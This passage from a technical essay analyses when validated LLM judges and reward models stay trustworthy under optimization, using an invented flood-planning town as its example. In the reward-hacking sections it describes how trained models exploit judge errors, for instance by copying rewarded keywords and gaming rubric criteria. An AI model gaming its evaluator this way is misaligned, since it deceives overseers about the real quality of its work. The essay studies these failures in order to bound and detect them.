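
Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

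Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. In an invented example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 80% of a new planner's plans. The corrected rate is 0.50/0.65, or 77%. The raw rate was only slightly too high because the good plans the judge rejected partly offset the bad plans it accepted.

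Most of the margin of error in the 77% comes from the human check. If the town estimated sensitivity from 100 acceptable plans and specificity from 100 unacceptable ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 84%, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of new plans.

Now suppose that specificity on the new plans is really 0.40. The judge still accepts 80% of them, but the true rate is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. The town couldn't detect this from the judge's verdicts, because the observed rate is 80% either way. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and 57% lies far outside it.

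Specificity can fall this much even if the judge doesn't change, because it is an average over different kinds of bad plan. Suppose the judge catches 90% of plans that the town can't afford, but only 20% of plans that push the flood onto a neighbouring village. If five in seven of the old planner's bad plans are unaffordable and the rest harm the neighbours, specificity is 0.70. If the new planner is better at budgeting, so that only two in seven of its bad plans are unaffordable, specificity falls to 0.40.

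This breaks a condition that Lee and colleagues state explicitly. Their correction assumes that the judge accepts truly good plans at the same rate in the human check as in the new data, and likewise for truly bad plans. The share of good plans can change freely, which is an advantage over some alternatives. Prediction-powered inference, for instance, adds the average gap between human and judge labels to the new observed rate. If half the checked plans were acceptable, the judge in the example would have accepted 62.5% of them, 12.5 points more than the humans did. Subtracting this gap from the observed 80% gives 67.5%, but the correct answer is 77%.

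Lee and colleagues confirm the advantage in simulations, but they hold the judge's error rates fixed, so the simulations can't show how often the rates carry over in practice. They also discuss letting the error rates depend on other features, such as response length. The town could similarly estimate specificity separately for unaffordable plans and for plans that harm the neighbours, if it could tell them apart.

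The correction is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because its denominator is then zero. This happens when a judge accepts good and bad plans at the same rate. One example is the judge that called every description accurate. We could not learn anything about the true rate from such a judge's verdicts, however many we collected.

Doing without the judge may also be more efficient. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of using a fixed number of human labels, which are measuring the judge's errors and labelling the new items directly. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and direct labelling gave the more precise estimate for all seven. On an easier benchmark, using the judge was more precise. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% before using the judge can be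 more precise. A town that can collect 200 panel verdicts might therefore learn more about a new planner's average by showing the panel 200 of that planner's plans, and it wouldn't have to assume anything about error rates.

Even a perfect correction of the acceptance rate doesn't change the individual verdicts. The dangerous flood judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%, and about 2% of the plans it accepts from the reference planner are bad. If a new planner writes bad plans half the time and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 70% of the plans, and the formula correctly estimates that 50% are good. But 29% of the accepted plans are bad, and the town has no way of knowing which ones.

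### Choosing between plans

Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, mentioned earlier, tests how well a judge chooses among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but its picks captured only 21% of the possible gain over random choice. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and the four answers to each were of broadly similar quality. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. Landesberg calls the reference scores proxies for true quality, so the experiment shows how selection can fail relative to a given standard but is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 predicts careful human judgment.

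Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, but these differences don't help in choosing an answer. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Ties caused much of the loss, because the choice between tied top answers is random. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons.

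Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain that GPT-5 captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement is large, but the pairs included 500 very easy ones that raise the totals. The result also covers only choices between two answers. When Landesberg had judges compare all four answers in pairs and accounted for the cost of the extra comparisons, pairwise judging did worse than scoring each answer separately, for both judges he tried. A town that wants to use pairwise judging to choose among four flood plans would therefore have to test it on sets of four.

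The choice of validation items matters just as much. Landesberg's model also wrote a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. So padding a validation set with obviously bad plans can make a mediocre judge look excellent. A judge's failure to catch bad plans can also go unnoticed if the set contains almost none.

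The main experiment mixed answers from different models, whereas a town would probably draw all its candidates from one planner. Landesberg tested answers from a single model in a pilot with 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. With so few prompts the 2.2% could be some way off, but the result suggests that a judge with a high overall correlation may still be poor at choosing among one planner's candidates.

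Landesberg also tried rescaling the judges' scores to fit the reference scores better. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged, since a rescaling that preserves order can't change which answer comes first. Similarly, the correction for sensitivity and specificity gives the town a better estimate of how many plans are acceptable but doesn't change which plan gets the top score, so validating a judge for averages doesn't validate it for selection.

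A judge can also choose well on average but badly on one kind of task. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues tested a judge on 485 tasks in which it had to pick the better of two answers. The judge passed their overall tests. But when its prompt asked for strict judging, it picked the answer labelled as better in only 58 of the 154 cases that required following precise instructions. Usami and colleagues counted ties as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the worse answer in the other 96.

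On a separate set of 102 tasks, Usami and colleagues found that one model picked the better answer 82% of the time with neutral instructions and 59% of the time with strict ones. They therefore define a judge as the model together with its prompt template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, and treat a change to any of these as a new judge. By this standard, a town that rewrites its judge's instructions after the human check no longer has a validated judge.

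### When more than one verdict is defensible

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each label, or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. But sometimes a single evaluator, after thinking carefully, concludes that either verdict would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a rating task indeterminate. This evaluator has reached a settled view, unlike someone who hasn't made up their mind about the plan.

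Most validations ask evaluators to pick one answer, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. Evaluators can instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set". Forced choice loses information. Suppose ten panellists all consider one flood plan clearly acceptable. For another plan, they all think acceptance and rejection are equally defensible, but they accept it when they have to choose. Both plans get ten acceptances, so no analysis of those labels could distinguish them. A third option, "both are reasonable", would make the difference visible.

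The choice of loss can change which judge scores best. In an invented example, a panel reads 100 plans and finds 80 clear-cut. It considers either verdict defensible for the other 20 but, out of caution, rejects them when it has to choose. Judge A also rejects these 20 and gets ten of the clear-cut plans wrong. Judge B gets every clear-cut plan right but accepts the 20 contested ones. Measured against the panel's forced choices, A scores 90% and B 80%. If we count only indefensible verdicts as errors, A scores 90% and B 100%.

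Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect in real judges when they had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of text from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge selected by conventional validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for indeterminacy. They attribute this to people and language models resolving ambiguous cases differently when they have to choose one answer. A judge then gains or loses points for how it chooses in cases where more than one answer is reasonable.

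Response sets have a weakness too, since a panel that marks both answers for every plan would make every judge look perfect. They also require the town to choose a cutoff for blocking plans. It might want to block any plan that a fifth of the panel could reasonably reject, or only plans that most of the panel would have to reject. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a matter of policy. The best judge for one cutoff may not be the best for another, so the town should choose its cutoff before it compares judges.

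### Whether the labels measure approval

All these statistics take the human labels as the standard. An instrument has construct validity if it measures the quality people use it to measure, called the construct. For a value judge, the construct is approval after careful reflection.

Zhang and Coston cite a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs (the label) as a stand-in for how much care they needed (the construct). Its cost predictions seemed equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups. More agreement with the cost data wouldn't have revealed this difference in health.

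*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't rely on overall agreement. The judge assesses whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect this, such as rearranging the clauses, and change it when a small edit makes the claim go beyond the evidence, such as replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits should matter. The test needs both kinds of edit because a judge that always gives the same verdict would get a perfect score on the first kind.

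At settings where seven judges were stable under irrelevant edits, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The judges detected that a claim had been broadened to cover more situations about 12 percentage points more often than they detected that it had been made more certain. High stability under irrelevant edits was therefore a poor guide to whether a judge responded to relevant ones.

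Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks miss this partly because surface features predict many of their labels. They wrote simple rules that use only features such as length and have no access to the construct. Given both answers side by side, the rules reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. When the rules saw one answer at a time, the same datasets looked sound. Attempts to remove such cues can also introduce new ones. One benchmark required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so "prefer the shorter answer" was right on 59.7% of pairs.

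If guessing gets half the pairs right, 55% is only slightly better than guessing, and a judge that scores 90% must be using something beyond the rules. People may also have good reasons to prefer longer answers, such as the extra information they contain. The rules show that part of a judge's agreement could come from surface features, but not whether a particular judge relies on them.

For the flood town, suppose the reference planner's better plans usually include a detailed cost table. A judge that favors plans with cost tables would agree with the panel quite often. If a new planner puts a cost table in every plan, that agreement will vanish. The town could check for this by editing plans it has already validated. It could add a table to a bad plan, and change "the farmers have agreed" to "the farmers will be told" in a good one. The panel would have to confirm which edits affect its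 approval, but rereading a plan after one change takes less time than studying a new one.

When the town describes its validated region, it therefore has to name the construct, the statistic it estimated and the use that statistic supports, as well as the plans in the region. For example, the dangerous judge accepts 97% of the reference planner's plans and the panel accepts 95%, which is close enough for most purposes if the town wants to estimate the panel's acceptance rate. But the same 1,000 pairs of verdicts show that the judge accepts 20 of the 50 plans the panel rejected, which matters if the town wants to keep bad plans out.

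## How far can a search for good plans move before the validation says nothing about the result?

The flood town measured its judge's 2% error rate on the reference planner's plans. The identity in the first section gives the exact rate under a new planner, but only if the town knows the density ratio $w(x)$ for every plan, which it almost never does. Sometimes it knows the largest value the ratio can take, which is enough to guarantee an upper bound on the new error rate.

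### The largest density ratio

Suppose no plan is more than $C$ times as likely under the new planner $Q$ as under the validation distribution $P$. If the judge's error rate on $P$ is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{err}_Q(J) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[w(x)\cdot\text{err}(x)\big] \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\text{err}(x)\big] = C\,\varepsilon.$$

This bound holds whatever causes the judge's errors. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because the new planner might produce every plan the judge misreads exactly $C$ times as often.

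With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the bound reaches 100% at $C = 50$, and a bound of 100% would hold even if the town had checked nothing. If the true rate is 3.1%, the upper end of the town's confidence interval, the bound reaches 100% at about $C = 32$.

### Keeping the best of n plans

For best-of-$n$ selection, $C$ is at most $n$. The chosen plan is one of the $n$ draws, so it can be of a given kind only if at least one draw is of that kind. The probability that at least one draw is of that kind is at most $n$ times the probability for a single draw.

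In the worst case, the judge gives its highest scores to the 2% of plans that it misreads. The town then picks a misread plan whenever at least one of the n plans it draws is misread, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$.

| Plans drawn | Chosen plan is an error, worst case | Bound, $n \times 2\%$ | If errors are unrelated to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | 32% | 2% |
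| 50 | 64% | 100% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 400% | 2% |

Sampling error in the 2% matters more as $n$ grows. At $n = 16$, the town's interval of 1.3% to 3.1% becomes a worst-case chance of 19% to 40% that it builds a misread plan. If the town will tolerate a 10% chance and assumes the 3.1% rate, it can draw only three plans.

Whether the worst case occurs depends on which mistakes make up the 2%. The last section's dangerous judge errs only by accepting bad plans, and these could have the highest scores. The fussy judge's mistakes are all rejections of good plans, so every plan it accepts from the validation set is good. If this pattern holds generally, the top-scoring plan is good whenever at least one draw passes, even if the town draws 200 plans.

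There are also cases in between. Suppose the misread plans are spread evenly over the top-scoring half of the reference planner's plans. The error rate in that half is 4%, and the chosen plan's error rate never exceeds 4%, however many plans the town draws. For the general case, let $e(u)$ be the error rate among plans that outscore a fraction $u$ of the reference planner's output. If there are no ties, the chosen plan is an error with probability

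$$\int_0^1 e(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du.$$

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula with the true quality of an answer in place of $e(u)$ to study what happens as $n$ grows. The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With 64 draws, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related argument that, in training, performance depends on the proxy's accuracy on high-quality responses rather than on its overall error.

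Only ten of the town's 1,000 checked plans are in the top 1%. Even if the judge was right about all ten, the error rate there could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Because the judge is cheap to run, the town could get a much tighter bound with fewer panel verdicts. It could have the judge score 10,000 fresh plans from the reference planner and the panel read the 100 with the highest scores. If the panel finds no errors, the error rate in the top 1% is below 3% at the same confidence.

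Some kinds of selection are less demanding. If the town draws plans until one passes the threshold, and the judge accepts 97% of them, no plan becomes more than 1/0.97 times as likely as before, so the error rate can hardly change. This limit holds only if each attempt is a fresh draw from the reference planner. The consultant in the first section rewrites rejected plans instead, so the number of attempts doesn't limit how common his favourite phrasing becomes.

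### Kinds of plan that the sample missed

The dam plans from the second section make up one in a thousand of the reference planner's plans, and the judge always misreads them. The town's sample of 1,000 checked plans had a 37% chance of including none of them. If the judge also gives dam plans its highest scores, one wins in 9.5% of searches with 100 draws and 63% of searches with 1,000. So a town can easily check 1,000 plans without seeing a dam plan and then choose one after a search.

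A judge that makes no errors on 1,000 plans could still have an error rate of about 0.3%. In the worst case, that gives a 26% chance that it has misjudged the plan it ranks highest out of 100.

By the same reasoning, to keep the worst case below 5%, with 95% confidence in the error rate, the town needs about 58 error-free checked plans for each plan it draws. The 1,000 plans it has checked would allow 17 draws if the judge had been right about all of them. A search over 1,000 plans would need around 58,000 error-free checked plans.

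Gui and colleagues prove a version of this for the quality of the chosen answer. A defect that affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of a judge's scores hardly shows until $n$ is around $1/\delta$. A developer may therefore see quality rise steadily up to $n = 256$ and still not know what happens at $n = 10{,}000$.

### Limits on KL divergence

Reinforcement learning gives no simple limit like $n$, because it changes the planner itself. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference planner, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new planner's plans:

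$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ln w(x)\big].$$

KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio over the new planner's plans, so it can stay small even when the ratio for a few plans is enormous. Suppose the reference planner writes a certain plan once in a million times, and the new planner writes it 10% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, although that plan has become 100,000 times as likely. Best-of-$n$ selection has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. At $n = 16$ this is larger, at 1.84 nats, but no plan becomes more than 16 times as likely.

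Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions that developers might hope for. Under global coverage, the density ratio stays below some constant for every planner that training could produce. This condition is very strong because the reference planner must write every possible plan with at least a modest probability, which is hard when plans are long. Coverage within a KL ball requires a bound only for planners whose KL divergence from the reference planner is below a given limit. Such a bound always exists in their setting, but it can be too large to be useful. If a planner writes some plan with probability $q$, a KL limit of $k$ nats lets the density ratio for that plan grow to around $e^{k/q}$. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the bound is reasonably small.

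The training method determines which condition matters. Online reinforcement learning computes the penalty on plans that the planner has just written, so a plan that the reference planner would never write receives an extremely large penalty. Direct preference optimization trains on stored comparisons and never samples new plans. Song and colleagues prove that this method needs global coverage, without which the trained planner's KL divergence from the reference planner can be infinite. In that case, the planner writes plans that could not have been in the validation set.

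For accept-or-reject verdicts, a KL limit still bounds the error rate, though loosely. The error rate rises most for a given KL divergence when all misread plans become more common by the same factor. With a validated error rate of 2% and a limit of 1.84 nats, it can reach about 63%. Best-of-16 has the same KL divergence, but its worst-case error rate is 28%. So reporting that a planner took the best of 16 is much more informative than reporting that it stayed within 1.84 nats.

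### Averaging the squared ratio

The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL about very large ratios but doesn't require a limit on the largest one. It is defined by $1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[w(x)^2]$. If $\Delta(x)$ is the size of the judge's error on a plan, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\Delta(x)\big] \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\Delta(x)^2\big]}.$$

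The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the validation distribution. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) relies on an inequality of this form, with the divergence defined as half of $\chi^2$.

Suppose the judge has a 2% error rate on the reference planner's plans, and a new planner copies that planner 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it writes dam plans of a kind that made up one in 10,000 of the old plans. Those plans are now about 101 times as likely, so the density-ratio bound on the error rate is 202%. The chi-squared bound is much lower, at 20%. It multiplies the square root of $1 + \chi^2$, which is about $\sqrt{2}$ here, by the root-mean-square error, which is $\sqrt{0.02}$. The actual error rate is at most 3%, even if the judge gets every extra dam plan wrong, so the chi-squared bound is still rather pessimistic here.

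For best-of-$n$ selection, $1 + \chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$. The resulting bound is 41% at $n = 16$, which is worse than the simple bound of 32%, and 71% at $n = 50$, where the simple bound is useless. By $n = 200$, both bounds are useless.

### Heavy-tailed errors

So far every wrong verdict has counted equally, but a judge that gives numerical scores can overrate some plans far more than others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the judge's score as the plan's true value plus an error. They show that a KL limit may give no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in $t$.

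Suppose the judge overrates a plan by more than $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$. One plan in 100 million is then overrated by more than 10,000 points. If a new planner writes such plans once in 1,000 times, its average score rises by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original planner is only 0.01 nats. If it instead writes plans overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times, its average score also rises by 10 points, but the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The average score can rise by any amount while the KL divergence approaches zero. Since nearly all the plans are the same as before, their true value needn't improve at all.

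A planner can't gain many points from the judge's errors with a small shift in its plans when large errors are exponentially rare. If the judge overrates a plan by more than $t$ points with probability $e^{-t}$, adding 10 points to the average score by favoring such plans requires a KL divergence of close to 10 nats, whatever $t$ the planner chooses. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed and has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

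Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are language models trained to output a score. The scores of ordinary text were roughly normally distributed, and an adversarial search for high-scoring text found nothing dangerous. Using the best input it found 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring, but the larger reward model had only 7 billion parameters, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors are probably not independent of the text's true quality in practice.

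Normal errors can be harmful if they depend on how good the plan is. Gui and colleagues consider a judge whose normally distributed errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to bad plans, and a long enough search does worse than picking at random. Arbital's example of the ten actions in the first section works the same way. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the search failed even though the judge ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

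A value judge that scores plans from 0 to 100 can't overrate one by 10,000 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. The harm from a bad plan has no such limit, however. If harm is heavy-tailed, some planner with a tiny KL divergence does enormous harm on average. A limit on the density ratio does help here, because the basic bound works for any quantity that is never negative:

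$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\text{harm}(x)] \le C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\text{harm}(x)].$$

The best of 16 plans therefore does, on average, at most 16 times the reference planner's average harm. That average is hard to estimate. If most of the harm comes from one ruinous plan in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 plans will probably not include one.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes $C$ in advance. It ranks the reference planner's plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Plans in that fraction become $1/q$ times as likely to be picked and the others are never picked, so $C = 1/q$.

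With $q$ at 10%, the flood town's error rate is at most 20%. The town could draw 10,000 plans and pick one at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores. Drawing a million plans and picking from the top 100,000 would leave the bound at 20%. A quantilizer therefore lets the town choose the amount of searching and the amount of risk separately, which best-of-$n$ selection does not.

The limit applies to good plans as well. If one plan in 10,000 is brilliant, a quantilizer with $q$ at 10% will pick a brilliant one at most once in 1,000 times. With an error rate of 2%, the guarantee also disappears once $q$ falls to 2%, because every plan in the top 2% could be an error. Kwa and colleagues analyse the same kind of selection by looking at plans whose scores exceed a threshold. If heavy-tailed errors dominate, the expected true value of a selected plan falls back to the average as the threshold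 rises, so a quantilizer is safe only if it stops at a moderate $q$.

Huang and colleagues propose a smoother version, which gives more weight to higher scores but caps the density ratio. They prove that its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

### How a small error can allow a large regret

A judge's error rate is an average over many plans, but a planner that maximizes the judge's score picks only one. Regret measures the loss from a bad pick as the difference in true value between the chosen plan and the best alternative.

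Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "error-regret mismatch" when a judge has low error but high regret. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch, and similar problems remain when training penalizes straying from the reference planner.

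These results fit together because the average error that counts as "sufficiently low" depends on the rarest plan the planner could choose. Suppose only ten plans are possible and the reference planner writes each at least 5% of the time. If the judge's average error is 0.1 points, its errors on any two plans add up to at most 2 points, because larger errors would push the average above 0.1. Choosing the top-scoring plan therefore loses at most 2 points compared with choosing the best one. If one plan's frequency drops to 0.1% and the average error stays at 0.1, the judge could overrate that plan by 100 points, and the planner would choose it every time.

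For best-of-$n$ selection, Huang and colleagues work out how regret depends on the number of draws. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on regret is

$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{n} + \sqrt{n \cdot \text{mean squared error}},$$

where coverage measures how rare good plans are under the reference planner. Drawing more plans makes it more likely that a good one is among them, which shrinks the left-hand term. It also gives the judge more chances to overrate something, which increases the right-hand one. They construct problems where best-of-$n$ really does this badly, so for a fixed error, regret can keep growing with $n$ until it is as large as possible.

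An intermediate $n$ is best, but finding it requires knowing the error and the coverage. Even then, regret shrinks only with the cube root of the mean squared error, while their capped method achieves the square root. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, these are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. They also prove that no selection method can do better than the square root in general, so a better search can't remove the part of the regret that comes from the judge's errors.

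### Over-optimization against language-model judges

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, its score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the stand-in's score followed

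$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proposed its best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the paper warns against using KL to compare different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences replacing the score from the reward model that stood in for human judgment.

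More recent work studies language models that grade answers against written rubrics, and these are closer to a value judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the model earned a reward for meeting them. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models that were not used in training graded the same answers.

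Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

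On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it were still rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end of training.

The two judges made similar mistakes. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were just on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini did this about seven times as often, but the mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. As we would expect from the density-ratio identity, training made familiar errors more common. This suggests that carefully examining a judge's errors before training can reveal what a planner will exploit. However, the error categories are broad and could hide new exploits.

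A judge that is wrong by the same amount on every answer gives training nothing to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and treats reward hacking as training that increases the average bias. Training can do this only if the bias varies between answers, as it does when a judge prefers long ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps. It looks for a growing gap because a fixed bias in either judge changes the size of the gap but doesn't make it grow.

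Even the stronger judge didn't protect overall quality. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time when it compared them without rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized them for being wrong or bloated. A town that validates its judge one criterion at a time could likewise end up with plans that meet every criterion but are worse overall.

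Mahmoud and colleagues' panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the judges, though it agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages could change with another run, but the weak judge produced the same pattern with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

### Do worst-case bounds overstate the harm?

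A natural objection to these bounds is that nobody arranges a judge's errors to get the highest scores. If typical errors are mostly unrelated to the score, the town could search quite freely and ignore the table.

Gui and colleagues tested something close to this with 13 reward models on five kinds of task, 65 combinations in all. They used public sets of 32 answers per question whose correctness is known, and checked whether the top-scoring eighth was correct more often than the average answer. It was in 59 combinations, and the other six were all in code generation. In the worst of those six, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

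Huang and colleagues searched much further, up to 8,192 answers per question. They used one small language model as the planner and tried four reward models on three sets of questions. In ten of the twelve combinations, the answer ranked highest out of 8,192 was correct more often on average than a single answer. Both exceptions involved the smallest reward model. With $n$ at 8,192, the worst-case bound is useless for any error rate above about 0.01%, so the typical result was far better than the guarantee. Landesberg's best-of-four picks also beat random choice, though not by much.

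Ordinary validation also did better than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of draws would help, using either the quality of the top-scoring answers or the reward model's overall ranking accuracy. Both measures worked very well, and the difference between them was too small to measure. For these reward models, high overall accuracy was a decent sign that the top scores were sound.

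The evidence has gaps because it comes from tasks with checkable answers and from reward models that score an answer with a number, whereas a value judge predicts approval of plans. Small changes to a judge can also matter a great deal. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model 256 answers to each maths problem but left out the question, the number of draws that gave the best result fell from 64 to 4. They traced at least part of this to a change in the chat format, because a version that kept the format and hid the question did much better.

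The searches that looked harmless also mostly chose among finished answers from a fixed model. Training can steer a planner towards the judge's errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an optimizer learned to copy the keywords that its judge rewarded, although nothing in its history suggested them, because that was an easier way to get the score. The same happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, even though that judge had agreed with the panel on most criteria beforehand.

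So the reply is right about many searches with a good judge and a fixed planner. But these experiments test whether searching beats picking at random, and a search can do that even as the judge's error rate rises. Suppose the reference planner writes bad plans 5% of the time, and the dangerous flood judge picks the plan it rates highest out of 16. If the chosen plan is bad 4% of the time, searching has helped the town, but the error rate is still twice the 2% that the town measured.

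## How can one tell whether a new plan or a new planner is inside the region?

The bounds on searching only help a town that knows how its plan was found. When a consultant hands over a finished proposal, the town usually doesn't know how many drafts he tried or what he changed between them. It can still examine the plan for signs that the judge may evaluate it incorrectly. If it expects many more plans from the same planner, it can also pay for a small new sample of human verdicts and test the judge against them.

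### Distance from the checked plans

The simplest sign is that a plan doesn't resemble anything the panel has read. An embedding makes this measurable. It is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The town embeds its 1,000 checked plans and the new plan with the same model, then computes the cosine distance between the new plan's list $a$ and each checked plan's list $b$:

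$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The town then averages the distances to, say, the five nearest checked plans. To choose a cutoff, it can compute the same average for each checked plan against the other 999, then flag any new plan whose average is higher than 95% of those. This rule flags about 5% of the reference planner's ordinary output.

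Chemical regulators have used a similar idea for two decades. A quantitative structure-activity relationship model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists the information that should accompany such a model before regulators consider it. The list includes "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions should be reliable. The OECD (2023) kept this item in its checklist for assessing these models.

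This is a precedent for the declared domain described earlier, and it has the same gap. The principles list the domain and the model's predictive performance as separate items, so a developer has to show for each model that errors grow with distance. They don't always, because two nearly identical molecules can have very different effects, which chemists call an "activity cliff".

A small edit about the farmers' consent could reverse the panel's verdict on a 40-page flood plan but would hardly change the plan's embedding. An ordinary levee plan written entirely in tables might have an embedding far from that of every checked plan, even though the judge evaluates it correctly.

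The town can test whether distance predicts errors by sorting its checked plans by distance and looking at where the judge's 20 errors fall. If ten are among the 100 most isolated plans, the error rate is 10% there and about 1% elsewhere, so distance is a useful warning. But a test based on 20 errors is rough, and it only covers distances that occur within the validation set. The resettlement plan is probably much farther out than any plan in that set.

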